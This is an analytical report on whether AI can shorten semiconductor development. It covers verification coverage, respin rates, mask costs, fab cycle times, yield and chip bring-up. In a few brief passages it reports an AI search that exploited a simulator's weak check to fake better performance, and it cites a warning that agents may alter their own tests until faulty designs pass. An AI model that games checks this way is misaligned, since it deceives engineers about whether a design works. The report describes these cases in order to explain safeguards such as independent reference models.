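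Engineers therefore measure coverage, the share of listed situations that their tests have reached. According to the *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation*, critical bugs escape even at 100% coverage. The list may omit the situation that causes the fault, or a test may reach that situation without checking the right result. A formal proof shows that a property, such as "two units never write to the same memory location at once", holds for every possible input. But engineers have to think of the property first, and the proof tool may run out of time or memory on a large design.

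A design and its tests can also share a mistake. Suppose a specification requires a value halfway between two numbers to round to the even one, but an AI model writes RTL that always rounds it up. If the model also writes the expected test results with the same error, the test will pass. Peddie reports in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* that one AI system generated both Redwood's RTL and its verification material. Cui and colleagues reduced this risk by using an independent reference model and keeping the AI agent away from the checking software.

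They were cautious because, in an earlier experiment, an AI search had found that a simulator did not properly enforce one of its checks. The search exploited the gap to drop memory traffic, which made performance appear better. *System Evaluation and Red-Teaming* (2026), a chapter of an online textbook, warns that automated searches often exploit such quirks when they optimize a simplified measure.

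More candidate designs require more checking, even if quick tests reject most of them. Late changes also add checking. If a design misses its timing target, Design Conductor 2.0 rewrites large parts of it, and each rewrite can introduce new bugs that require another round of tests.

AI can write tests and trace failures too, so verification labor should also get cheaper. The NSF report is pessimistic about this, but it is based on a December 2024 workshop, held before the agents described here existed. Verification would still take machine time and human review. When Cui and colleagues ran their compiler agents on 16 reported bugs in parallel, the agents finished in less than 45 minutes. A graduate student then needed about an hour per bug to review the proposed fixes. Verkor likewise calls human review "the major bottleneck" for its newer agent.

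### Will development cycles fall to a third?

Chen (2026), a senior architect at the accelerator company Tenstorrent, predicts in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected* that cycles could fall to a third of their present length and that many projects will take 6–9 months. Chen expects engineers to fix design problems in days instead of weeks and to spend less time waiting, coordinating and handing off work. Chen also expects test-chip turnaround to fall from months toward days. Leading-edge wafers alone take three months or more, so at the leading edge a turnaround of days could apply only to substitutes such as FPGAs.

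Verkor is more optimistic about the work before tapeout. It expects teams to tape out the most complex chips in 3–6 months instead of 18–36, assuming that coding, verification and layout all get faster. This comparison exaggerates the gain, because the 18–36 months cover the whole path to market. The earlier estimate for the stages before tapeout was 12–24 months, so finishing them in 3–6 months would be a fourfold speed-up.

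Zalcberg agrees that AI already helps engineers write code and is starting to help them debug, but expects the bottleneck to move rather than disappear. A software agent can test its work within seconds, while a chip-design agent may have to wait overnight. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), an industry survey, gives this argument some support, reporting that verification takes about half of project time. Cui and colleagues also expect the time spent writing code to shrink first, making checking a larger share of the remaining work.

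Chen and Zalcberg disagree mainly about how quickly companies can test a full-size chip. Chen assumes that testing will speed up along with design, while Zalcberg thinks chip agents lag behind software agents because testing is slow. Verkor's results show that agents can run the whole loop on small designs, but not how long an agent would need to verify a large accelerator well enough to risk paying for a mask set.

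Chen does not say whether the forecast includes manufacturing. If it does, the 44-month example would shrink to just under 15 months, about as long as it would take with no design time and no respin. If the forecast covers only the work before tapeout, that work would fall from 24 months to eight. The whole project would then take 28 months, making it about 1.6 times as fast.

TSMC's customers want a cut from 18 months to 12. If that cut applied to the work from RTL to tapeout, the example would take 38 months, a speed-up of 1.16. The published evidence supports this gain better than the larger one, although OpenAI's claim of nine months for Jalapeño suggests that larger gains are possible.

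## First-silicon success and the cost of respins

A respin with a full mask set takes 6–10 months once engineers know the fix, so a company that tapes out six months early can lose all that time if its chip needs one. The benefit of faster design therefore depends partly on how often first versions fail and whether AI makes failure more or less likely. In a 2026 industry survey, only 5% of participants working on custom chips reported first-silicon success.

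### What sends a chip back

Logic errors caused the most respins in a 2022 survey, followed by analog faults, power consumption, clocking and low yield, according to SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*. A logic error is a mistake in what the circuit computes, and one that survives verification usually appears only when several rare events happen at once.

Analog circuits work with continuously varying voltages instead of ones and zeros. An accelerator needs them to generate its clock and to exchange data with HBM and other chips, but they may behave differently in silicon than in simulation. Trouble tuning them contributed to 41% of respins in 2020, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *ASIC/IC Verification Trends With A Focus On Factors Of Silicon Success*. Only about 16% of those cases involved chips at 7 nanometers or below, so using an older process doesn't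 avoid the problem.

Power faults include overheating and brief voltage drops, which can occur when many arithmetic units switch on together. Clocking faults often arise where a signal passes between parts of a chip that run on separate clocks. In 2024, 95% of designs had at least two separate clocks, and ordinary simulation doesn't easily expose these faults, as Sigasi's *Verification is eating the schedule* points out.

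Slowing the clock fixes a timing fault in which a signal arrives too late for the next clock tick. But a signal can also arrive too early and overwrite a value before the circuit has stored it. A slower clock doesn't help then, because the overwriting and the storing both follow the same tick.

Hardware and firmware can each pass their own tests and still fail together, for example if the firmware cuts power to a block that is still sending data. A logically correct design can also yield so few working chips that the company changes it, as NVIDIA did with a Blackwell mask in 2024.

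Many logic faults start with the specification. Siemens' *The 2022 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (2022) lists design errors as the main root cause of logic faults, but also notes frequent complaints about wrong, incomplete or changing specifications. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys attributes 70% of respins to design errors caused by specification changes. That share is probably too high, since Siemens counts design errors and specification problems separately. Faster verification does little to help when a chip correctly follows an outdated specification. A shorter project might help more, because the specification has less time to change.

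### Repairs with and without new masks

A chip's transistors are in its lower layers, beneath the metal wires that connect them. In a metal-only respin, engineers keep the transistors and change some of the wiring. Siemens contrasts this with a base-layer change, which alters both the transistors and the metal and so needs many more new masks.

Designers prepare for metal-only repairs by scattering unused gates through the layout. Synopsys' *ECO Kits* describes a more flexible version, in which filler cells become working gates once new wiring connects them. Designers can also ask the factory to hold some wafers before it adds the metal. If the first chips have a fault, the factory finishes the held wafers with the corrected wiring instead of starting new ones. Metal-only repairs can't fix a badly designed transistor, and a large change may need more spare gates than the layout has near the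 fault.

The table compares the possible responses for a leading-edge accelerator. The time for a full respin is the sum of the stage estimates given earlier, and the mask cost is the *Design Conductor 2.0* estimate for N2. The other entries are rough estimates.

| Response | Time once engineers know the fix | One-time cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware or compiler workaround | Days to weeks | Labor | Often costs some speed |
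| Disabling a feature | Days to weeks | Labor | Customers lose the feature |
| Lower clock | Days to weeks | Labor and retesting | Slower chip |
| Metal-only respin with held wafers | 2–4 months | $1–5 million for masks | Only small changes are possible |
| Metal-only respin with new wafers | 4–7 months | The same, plus wafers | Only small changes are possible |
| Respin with a full mask set | 6–10 months | More than $30 million for masks, plus wafers | Engineers may introduce new faults |

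Suppose a chip works but runs 10% slower than planned. If hardware performance doubles every 24 months, that loss equals less than four months of progress, so selling the slower chip is better than waiting seven months for a respin. Waiting would be better only if the chip ran more than 18% below its target. The company can also sell the slow version while the factory makes the corrected one.

For a successful accelerator, the delay from a respin can cost far more than the masks. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* warns that one respin can wipe out a whole product cycle. If a company releases a new chip every year, a ten-month respin leaves the delayed chip only two months on the market before its successor is due.

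### The 2026 Siemens and Wilson survey

Every two years, Siemens EDA commissions Wilson Research Group to survey engineers and managers about their projects. Siemens EDA reports that the 2026 survey had 604 qualified participants. Of these, 320 worked on integrated circuits (IC) or application-specific integrated circuits (ASIC), the two categories that cover custom chips, and 284 on FPGA projects.

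*The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens, 2026) reports that 5% of IC/ASIC participants had first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. Most projects were behind schedule. FPGA projects don't need respins because engineers can reprogram the chips, but their results also worsened. Siemens reports that 98% of FPGA participants had at least one significant bug reach production, up from the 87% that Sigasi gives for 2024.

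Siemens reports in its public summary that the overwhelming majority of respondents needed more than one spin before production, but it gives no figures. It names logic and functional errors as a major cause of respins, and lists firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing as other contributors. The charts are in Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Data Atlas* (2026), which is open only to registered members.

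These are the results of the last four surveys for IC/ASIC projects:

| Survey | First-silicon success | Behind schedule | How Siemens now says it recruited participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32% | 68% | Industry lists |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% | Industry lists |
| 2024 | 14.4% | 75% | Sample provider |
| 2026 | 5% | Most | Sample provider |

### How far to trust the 5% figure

Five percent of 320 is 16 people. If all 320 answered the question and were a random sample of the industry, the true share would probably lie between 3% and 8%. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the fall from 14.4%, but the participants were not a random sample.

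Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that the company recruited participants from industry lists until 2022, including the membership of its own training site, and switched to a commercial sample provider in 2024. Siemens advises caution when comparing results from before and after the switch. The fall from 24% to 14.4% spans the switch, so it could partly reflect a different group of participants. The falls from 32% to 24% and from 14.4% to 5% are better evidence of a real decline, because the two surveys in each comparison used the same general method.

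Even the 2024 method is uncertain. Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes a randomized sample drawn from several acquired industry lists, which doesn't obviously match the later account of a sample provider. Some questions in 2024 also had many missing answers. If the question about spins was one of them, and people with troubled projects tended to skip it, the 14.4% was too high and the fall since then was smaller than reported.

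The mix of chips has also changed, with embedded processors present in 84% of IC/ASIC projects in 2024 and 97% in 2026. This shift could explain the whole decline only if about 75% of chips without processors worked the first time and just 3% of chips with processors did, which is hard to believe when the overall rate was around 30% for two decades. A larger share of AI accelerators and other very complex chips might explain more of it. Siemens reports particularly strong participation from CPU, GPU and accelerator projects, so the result may describe accelerators better than it describes ordinary chips.

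The survey also counts respondents rather than chips, so two engineers on the same project could both report its failure, and a chip that sells millions counts the same as one that sells hundreds. Some respins are planned, and according to Schirrmeister, some large chipmakers allow for as many as four. The headline figure also counts a small wiring change the same as a full new mask set.

Siemens sells verification tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It tried to limit bias in its 2024 report by leaving out its customer list, and Harry Foster, the study's author, doesn't claim to know why success fell. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* suggests that risk has moved toward interactions between hardware, firmware and workloads, but acknowledges that each piece of evidence could have other explanations.

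For a new leading-edge accelerator, a 70–95% chance of at least one respin is a reasonable assumption. The lower end matches the industry's long-run record and the upper end matches the 2026 survey.

### Why 5% does not mean 19 respins

If every version of a chip had an independent 5% chance of success, a project would need 1/0.05 = 20 versions on average, or 19 respins. At five to ten months each, the respins would take 8 to 16 years. About 77% of projects would still lack a working chip after five versions, yet even the cautious chipmakers Schirrmeister describes plan for no more than five.

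The calculation is wrong because the attempts are not independent. Engineers learn what is wrong with the first version and correct it in the second, so the second is much more likely to work. Semiconductor Engineering's *ASIC/IC Trends With A Focus On Factors Of Silicon Success* reports that in the 2018 survey, first-silicon success was getting worse while success with the second version had improved.

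A second version can still fail. If a fault keeps the memory interface from starting, engineers can't properly test anything that depends on memory until they have new chips, and they may then find more faults. Suppose the first version has a 5% chance of success, the second 60%, the third 80%, and the fourth always works. The expected number of respins is 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.2, or about 1.4.

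### The expected delay

In the 44-month example, a respin adds five months, so the expected delay is 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 months if the chance of a respin is 95%, and 3.5 months if it is 70%. The difference between the industry's long-run record and the 2026 result therefore changes the expected delay by only 1.25 months, or 2.5 months if a respin takes ten.

A fuller estimate separates the kinds of respin. The probabilities below are illustrative, and the added months include finding the fault.

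| Outcome | Probability | Added months | Expected delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version goes into production | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| One metal-only respin | 45% | 4 | 1.8 |
| One respin with a full mask set | 30% | 9 | 2.7 |
| A full respin, then a metal-only one | 20% | 13 | 2.6 |
| **Total** | 100% | | **7.1** |

With these figures, the project takes about 46 months. If better checking doubled first-silicon success to 10% and the other outcomes became proportionally less likely, the company would save only about 11 days. If its engineers instead found metal-only repairs for half of the chips in the third row, it would save about 23 days. Preventing the second respin in the last row would save about 24 days.

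The estimate may be too high for some projects, because programmers can keep developing software on the faulty first chips while the factory makes the next version. If software would have delayed the launch anyway, a metal-only respin might add no further delay.

### Does AI make respins more or less likely?

AI could prevent respins by writing more tests and finding more faults before tapeout. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that projects in the 2024 survey needed fewer respins if they used formal proof and other advanced methods. This correlation may not be causal, because companies that use these methods may also have better engineers.

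Experiments with AI have mostly covered small circuits. *Inference-Time Scaling in Agentic Hardware Verification Workflows* (2026) describes using Claude Opus 4.8 to write testbenches for four bus components. For one, a bridge between two kinds of bus, compiler messages alone helped little because the testbench compiled but still broke the bus protocol. More structured feedback exposed the mistake, and a further step raised functional coverage from 69% to 100%. All the added feedback cost about $1, which is cheap enough to repeat across thousands of blocks, but many of the failures that Siemens describes arise when blocks that work on their own interact.

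*Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026) sets a stricter test, in which AI agents had to repair faulty RTL so that a formal tool could prove every required property. The agents repaired an arithmetic unit in all five attempts, taking about 17 seconds each time, but failed all five times on a counter. The tool found that the counter could never reach a situation it was supposed to reach, which can make a proof about that situation meaningless.

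People still do much of the correcting in larger projects. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026) reports that 71.6% of 232 AI-assisted tasks succeeded, with a manual-edit rate of 49.2%. Wang warns that an agent may alter its own test until a faulty design passes, and that asking several models to run the same flawed check adds little confidence.

AI could also lead to more respins. If design labor is cheap, companies may attempt more complex chips, or tape out more chips with the same number of experienced reviewers. Matt Graham of Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that some companies had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year, without hiring enough people to match. Foster reports lower success among carmakers, cloud companies and others that are new to chip design, and cheap design labor would probably attract more newcomers.

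A company might even choose a higher risk of failure to get a chip sooner. Suppose cutting verification lets it tape out three months earlier but raises the chance of a nine-month respin by 20 percentage points. The extra risk adds 1.8 months of expected delay, so the chip still arrives 1.2 months sooner on average. It also adds about $6 million to expected mask spending, which a large accelerator company could easily afford. The first-silicon success rate could therefore keep falling while chips arrive faster.

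In Siemens' 2026 survey, *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of participants said they use AI beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated into verification. The benefits they mentioned most often were higher productivity and faster debugging. These results don't settle how AI affects first-silicon success. AI use may have spread while first-silicon success fell, but harder chips could explain both trends, and the survey counts older machine-learning and optimization methods as AI.

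Companies' own records would provide better evidence. For each chip, a company could record the size, process node, share of reused blocks and amount of AI used in the design, along with the type of each respin and the months from first tapeout to production. It could then compare similar chips designed with different amounts of AI. Counting respins alone would miss a shift from respins that need a full mask set to repairs that change only the metal layers.

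A company could run a quicker test by giving an agent the frozen RTL from a past tapeout and checking whether the agent finds the faults that engineers later found in silicon. The company would also have to count false alarms, since engineers can't investigate thousands of them before each tapeout.

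## Mask making, fabrication, packaging and yield

The 44-month example allows five months from tapeout to first silicon. Most of this is time on expensive machines or waiting for them, and very little is design labor.

### From layout to masks

Features on a leading-edge chip are so small that light rounds off their corners and changes the width of neighboring lines. Computational lithography software reshapes the pattern on each mask to offset this distortion. Other software then converts the corrected shapes into instructions for the mask writer, a machine that draws the pattern on a coated plate with electron beams.

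Older mask writers use a single beam. An abstract about IMS Nanofabrication's machines, published by Technikum Wien (2026), claims that the newest one uses 590,000 beams and cuts writing time more than tenfold for 2-nanometer masks. The average mask took about 12 hours on a multi-beam writer in 2020, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *eBeam Initiative Surveys Report Upbeat Photomask Market Outlook*. A mask set for a node between 7 and 11 nanometers had 76 masks on average, according to a 2017 survey covered in Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey*. At 12 hours per mask, one writer would need 38 days to finish the set, so splitting it among several writers saves weeks.

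The lithographer Harry Levinson argues in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Technology Faces A New Set Of Challenges* that inspecting and repairing masks is now a bigger problem than writing them. The mask maker scans each plate for defects, confirms they are real, repairs them and checks the repairs. The finest layers need masks for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which take longer. Glen Scheid of the memory maker Micron explains that engineers first have to map the flaws in a blank EUV plate so they can position the pattern to avoid them.

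In the 2017 survey, average turnaround was nearly 12 days per mask for 10 and 7 nanometers, twice as long as for 28 nanometers. Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey 2019 eBeam Initiative Mask Makers Survey Results* (2019) gives 11 days for similar nodes. Both figures are probably too low for today's leading edge, since fewer than one in 200 masks in the 2019 survey were EUV masks. The estimate in *ZettaLith* is much longer, at 2–3 months, because it covers a complete mask set and its data preparation.

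A foundry can shorten the wait for masks by starting wafers when the masks for the first layers are ready. If each layer takes 1.5 days, the factory doesn't need the 40th mask until about two months after it starts the first layer. But a late mask for an early layer delays every layer after it.

### What a mask set costs

*Design Conductor 2.0* estimates that an N2 mask set costs more than $30 million, but it cites no source, so the figure is only a rough guide. EUV masks account for much of the cost. Levinson says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key To The* (2025) that an EUV mask costs about six times as much as an ordinary optical mask. If a $30 million set had 25 EUV masks and 55 optical ones, each EUV mask would cost about $880,000 and each optical mask about $146,000, and the EUV masks would make up 73% of the total.

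Volume production can require more than one copy of a mask. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change*, Ezequiel Russell of Micron says his company needs duplicate EUV masks to keep its machines running while it cleans and inspects the originals.

Jim Wiley, a consultant on the 2025 panel, calls masks a dominant part of one-time engineering cost at the leading edge. But *Design Conductor* puts the cost of a whole chip at $400 million or more, and a $30 million mask set is at most 7.5% of that. Wiley's description may fit a startup with a small design team better than it fits NVIDIA, and it would fit more companies if design labor became almost free.

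Christopher Progler of the mask maker Photronics told Semiconductor Engineering that delivery time now matters more than cost to many customers. An accelerator company that expects billions of dollars in sales would pay a few million more to get its masks a month sooner.

### Why a wafer takes months

To make one layer, the factory typically deposits a material or implants atoms in the wafer, coats it with a light-sensitive film, exposes the film through a mask, etches the pattern, and then cleans and measures the result. Each layer sits on the previous one, so the factory can't work on several layers of a wafer at once. EmbeddedRelated, in an article on cycle times, suggests a simple way to estimate the total:

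wafer cycle time = number of mask layers × average days per layer

A chip with 80 mask layers takes 120 days to fabricate, or about 17 weeks, at 1.5 days per layer. According to EmbeddedRelated, one to two days per layer is normal, which would mean 80 to 160 days for the same chip. Robert Leachman of UC Berkeley said in 2017 that the best factories needed 0.8 days per layer, which would mean 64 days.

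Wafers move through the factory in batches called lots, which spend most of their time waiting for a machine, according to EmbeddedRelated. Factory owners accept the waiting because idle machines are expensive. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, Aki Fujimura of the mask software company D2S gives a projected price of $350 million for one next-generation EUV machine.

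Queueing theory shows that waits grow rapidly as a machine gets busier. Suppose lots arrive at a single machine at random times and their processing times also vary at random. If the average processing time is *p* hours and the machine is busy a fraction *u* of the time, the average lot spends *p*/(1 − *u*) hours there, including the wait. With one hour of processing, that is 2 hours when the machine is busy half the time, 5 hours at 80% and 10 hours at 90%. Real factories control the flow of lots better than this, but they face the same trade-off. A factory could easily shorten its cycle time by starting fewer wafers, but it would then sell fewer chips.

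*Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage* (Yinug, 2021), from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), says advanced processes take 14–20 weeks. The most recent figure comes from Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry, which compares its own plans with a typical 120 days for 2-nanometer wafers, according to *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025). A presentation hosted by EUV Litho gives an older example with 66 masks at 1.3 days each, although the slide misprints the unit as layers per day.

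| Source | Process | Time in the factory |
|---|---|---|
| EUV Litho | 14 nm, 66 masks | About 13 weeks |
| Leachman, in EmbeddedRelated | 7 nm, 80–85 masks | About 12 weeks |
| SIA (2021) | Advanced processes | 14–20 weeks |
| Rapidus, in van Gerven | 2 nm, typical | About 17 weeks |
| Rapidus, in van Gerven | 2 nm, its own target | About 7 weeks |

The typical 2-nanometer figure falls in the middle of the SIA's range, so there is little sign that leading-edge factories have become faster or slower since 2021. Rapidus markets itself on speed and so has a reason to make its competitors look slow, but the formula gives the same result with plausible inputs.

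EUV has reduced the number of masks. Fujimura says that some chips needed more than 100 before EUV, because older machines had to print a single fine layer in two or three exposures. This reduction may not last, since Fujimura and other members of the 2025 cost panel expect future nodes to need several EUV exposures for some layers.

Rapidus plans to cut fabrication time to 50 days by processing wafers one at a time instead of in batches. It doesn't expect mass production until 2027, so nobody yet knows whether it can do this in a busy factory. In the 44-month example, wafers go through the factory three times, for first silicon, the respin and the production ramp. Saving 70 days each time would shorten the project by about seven months, making it 1.19 times as fast. Eliminating the architecture stage would save less time than that.

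### Paying for speed

Rapidus promises to finish ordinary lots in 50 days and hot lots, which skip the queues, in 15. This suggests that even in its fast factory, ordinary lots would spend most of their time waiting. Each hot lot makes other customers' wafers wait longer, and if every lot had priority, none would move faster. Priority is therefore a good way to speed up first silicon or a respin, which need only a few lots, but a poor way to speed up volume production.

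When a company has a foundry hold wafers for metal-only repairs, the time saved depends on which layer the foundry stops after. Suppose it stops 80-layer wafers after layer 50, before most of the wiring. Once the corrected masks are ready, the remaining 30 layers take 45 days at 1.5 days per layer, compared with 120 days for new wafers. Stopping after layer 30 would let engineers change more of the chip, but finishing would take 75 days. If the fault is in a layer the foundry has already made, the company loses the wafers. Some companies also hold wafers for commercial reasons. EmbeddedRelated quotes Pericom Semiconductor, a maker of simpler chips, as saying it could turn its held wafers into various products in as little as five weeks.

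The boldest option is to order production wafers before validation ends. Suppose a company orders 2,000 wafers early and has the foundry hold them after layer 50, by which point it has paid $15,000 per wafer, or $30 million in total. In the illustrative outcomes used earlier for respins, half of all projects need a full new mask set, which would turn the held wafers into scrap, so the expected loss is $15 million. In the other half, the company gets its production chips up to 75 days sooner. If it saves the full 75 days, the expected gain is about 1.25 months, and ordering early is worthwhile if a month is worth more than $12 million, which it probably is for a major accelerator.

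If the foundry finished the wafers without stopping, the company could save the full 120 days, but a fault in the wiring could ruin those wafers too. The company can reduce this risk by waiting a few weeks for the first test results before ordering.

### Packaging and test

When a wafer is finished, a machine touches each die with fine probes and records whether it works. The packaging plant then cuts up the wafer and discards the dies that failed. For an accelerator in a CoWoS package, the plant attaches the good dies and the HBM stacks to an interposer, a thin layer that carries the wiring between them. It then mounts the interposer on a larger base, adds a lid and tests the finished package.

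The SIA allowed up to six weeks for assembly, packaging and test, and ECIA, an electronics trade association, gives 4–8 weeks for final assembly and test. Both figures are for chips in general. An accelerator has more parts to join and test, so the earlier estimate of 1–2 months holds only if the packaging plant has free capacity.

One bad connection at this stage can waste every part in the package. Suppose a package contains two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, and the plant attaches each part successfully 99% of the time. The chance that all ten are attached successfully is 0.99^10, or about 90%. About one package in ten would fail even though every part passed its own test.

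Data analysis can shorten testing somewhat. In an NXP study described by Wang, chips went through 41–164 tests each, and the researchers proposed dropping 42–74% of the tests for some devices. The share of testing time saved could be much smaller, because some tests take far longer than others. Dropping tests also increases the risk of shipping faulty chips and can remove data that engineers need to improve yield.

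### Yield

Dust and processing errors leave defects scattered over a wafer. Let *A* be the area of a chip and *D* the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. An average chip then has *A* × *D* defects. If the defects fall independently and at random, the Poisson distribution gives the share of chips with none:

*Y* = e^(−*AD*)

A large accelerator die might measure 8 square centimeters. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, it has 0.8 defects on average, so the yield is e^(−0.8), or 45%. A die half that size would yield 67%. The larger die works only if both halves are free of defects, and the probability of that is 0.67 × 0.67, or 45%. One reason to build an accelerator from several smaller dies is that the factory then throws away only the defective ones, although the packaging plant has more parts to join.

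The Poisson model is usually too pessimistic for large dies because real defects tend to cluster. When several land on the same chip, more of the other chips have none. A common correction is *Y* = (1 + *AD*/*α*)^(−*α*), where a smaller *α* means more clustering. With *α* = 2, the yield in the example rises from 45% to 51%.

Spare units help much more. Most of an accelerator consists of copies of the same arithmetic unit, and engineers can switch off a broken copy. Suppose 100 copies take up 6 of the 8 square centimeters, and the company needs only 98 of them to work. The circuits in the other 2 square centimeters have no spares, and they are free of defects in e^(−0.2) = 82% of chips. The copies contain 0.6 defects on average, and the chance of two defects or fewer is 98%. The yield is therefore 82% × 98% = 80%. The company gives up 2% of the chip's arithmetic units and gets almost 80% more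 chips to sell. More spare copies would add little, because defects in the other circuits limit the yield to 82%.

### How yield improves

The next table applies the same model at progressively lower defect densities, assuming about 65 of these dies fit on a standard 300-millimeter wafer.

| Defects per square centimeter | Yield without spares | Yield with two spare units | Good chips per wafer, with spares |
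|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4% | 26% | 17 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 59% | 38 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 80% | 52 |
| 0.05 | 67% | 90% | 59 |

To supply 100,000 chips, the company would need about 5,900 wafers at the highest defect density and 1,900 at a density of 0.1. So when wafers are scarce, low yield delays large deployments even if the first chips arrive on time.

Engineers improve yield by finding which step causes a defect, changing it and checking the next wafers. If they had to wait for finished wafers every time, they could complete only three rounds a year with a 120-day cycle, or seven with a 50-day cycle. In practice, they run several experiments at once and inspect wafers partway through. The SIA allows about 24 weeks for perfecting a chip's fabrication process and ramping up yield and volume.

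A new accelerator on an established node benefits from what the foundry has already learned from other customers' chips. But its layout can have its own problems, such as a pattern that prints badly on every wafer. Better cleaning won't fix that pattern, and the company may need a new mask.

### What faster computation can shorten

When TSMC and Synopsys adopted NVIDIA's cuLitho software for mask calculations in 2024, NVIDIA claimed that it ran one workload 60 times faster (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's generative AI tool delivers a radical 60X performance boost for chipmakers*, 2024). Wang gives a speed-up of 40–60 times for specific workflows. NVIDIA also said that 350 of its H100 systems could replace 40,000 systems with ordinary processors.

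A mask set that needs 30 million processor-hours takes 750 hours, or about a month, on 40,000 processors. Running the calculation 40 times faster would cut that to 19 hours. The 44-month project would then take 43 months, a speed-up of 1.02, or 42 months if the respin also needed a full mask set.

The wafers would still take as long to make as before, because calculating the masks doesn't speed up the etching machine or shorten the queue for it. The foundry calculates the masks once, before it needs them, but every wafer then has to go through exposure, etching and the other steps for each layer.

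In 2026, NVIDIA reported smaller gains at TSMC, where cuLitho improved either cost effectiveness or cycle time by 20–50% at the same cost of ownership. If that meant 20–50% less time for the month-long calculation, it would save 6–16 days. The new figure is probably lower because it compares systems of equal cost, while the older claims compare how fast particular calculations run. Mask makers may also use part of any gain to make more elaborate masks, such as those with curved shapes, which print more accurately than traditional rectangular ones but require more data and computation.

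Better masks could indirectly shorten the time it takes to make a wafer. Germain Fenger of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that advanced mask calculations can let a factory print a layer in one exposure instead of several. At 1.5 days per layer, each wafer would be finished six days sooner if this eliminated four masks.

AI can also help inside the factory. According to NVIDIA, TSMC uses machine learning to reduce variation across thousands of process steps. Quartz (2026) reports that TSMC uses NVIDIA's tools for defect inspection and scheduling. Faster defect analysis could speed up the yield ramp, though engineers still need new wafers to confirm that a fix works.

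Wang cites an industry analysis that links AI in factories to 3–5% more equipment throughput in some applications. In the queueing example, making a machine that is busy 90% of the time 5% faster cuts the average lot's time there from 10 hours to 6.7, if the number of lots stays the same. The saving is this large only at a machine with a long queue. Most of it disappears if the foundry starts 5% more wafers, which it is likely to do when customers want more accelerators than it can make.

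## Chip bring-up, system integration and the Blackwell delays

The design company first receives perhaps a few dozen to a few hundred packaged chips. Its engineers then have a few months to find out whether the foundry should make hundreds of thousands more.

### Bring-up, step by step

The times below are rough estimates for an accelerator that needs no respin. The later steps overlap, so the whole process takes about 2–6 months.

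| Step | What engineers do | What they may find that simulation missed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First power-on | Raise the voltage slowly, watch the current and read the chip's identity code | Short circuits, excessive leakage | Hours to days |
| Clocks and resets | Start the clock generators and wake each block in order | A generator that is unstable in real silicon | Days |
| Memory and chip-to-chip links | Tune the timing and voltage of each connection | Electrical noise, bad contacts in the package | 1–4 weeks |
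| Firmware | Run the code that starts the chip and controls its power | Faults that depend on real delays and temperatures | 2–6 weeks |
| Real workloads | Run AI models for days at a time | Rare logic errors, sudden voltage drops | 4–12 weeks |
| Characterization | Measure many chips across voltages and temperatures | Chips that fail near the edge of the permitted range | 3–8 weeks |
| Reliability qualification | Run chips hot and at high voltage | Wear and weak connections | 8–12 weeks |
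| Release to production | Set the test limits and choose the firmware version | Tests that reject good chips or pass bad ones | 1–3 weeks |

The memory links show why simulation isn't enough. Each NVIDIA Blackwell GPU has eight stacks of HBM with 1,024 data wires per stack, and the memory controller must find settings at which it reads every wire correctly. Engineers simulate these wires, but real ones differ from package to package and pick up noise when the processor draws a lot of power.

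Real workloads expose rare faults because the chip is so fast. At 1.5 GHz, it runs about 1,500 times faster than an emulator, so one hour on the chip covers as many clock cycles as two months of emulation. But engineers can't see most of the signals inside a finished chip, so when a model crashes, they often have to reproduce the fault on an emulator to find its cause.

Characterization is mostly measurement. Suppose engineers test 50 chips at 10 voltages, 20 clock speeds and 5 temperatures, and each test takes five minutes. With ten test stations, this takes about 17 days. An agent or any engineer could set up a faster search that finds the highest working clock speed by repeatedly halving the range. This requires five tests instead of 20 at each voltage and temperature, so the work takes just over four days.

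Qualification is harder to shorten. JESD47, a common standard from the industry body JEDEC, calls for running 231 chips from three production lots for 1,000 hours at 125 °C or more. If none fail, the company can be 90% confident that fewer than 1% of its chips would fail the same test. Wong and colleagues give 72–168 hours for stress tests, which is closer to the length of the standard's separate check for early failures.

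Heat speeds up many kinds of wear. Engineers estimate by how much with the Arrhenius equation:

acceleration = e^((*E*/*k*) × (1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂))

Here *E* is the energy needed to set off the wear process, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the temperatures in normal use and in the test, in kelvin. With a typical *E* of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 125 °C ages about ten times faster than one at 85 °C, so 1,000 hours of testing represents a little over a year of use. Raising the voltage speeds up aging further. At 150 °C the engineers would need only about 300 hours, but that much heat can cause failures that would never happen in a data center. Testing more chips at once doesn't reveal a fault any sooner if it takes 800 hours to develop.

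### Why racks need a further stage

A chip that passes all these tests can still fail in a rack. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack links 72 Blackwell GPUs so that they act as a single GPU (NVIDIA's *Earnings Call Transcript*, August 2024). It needs separate switch chips and about 5,000 copper cables, and it draws roughly 120 kilowatts.

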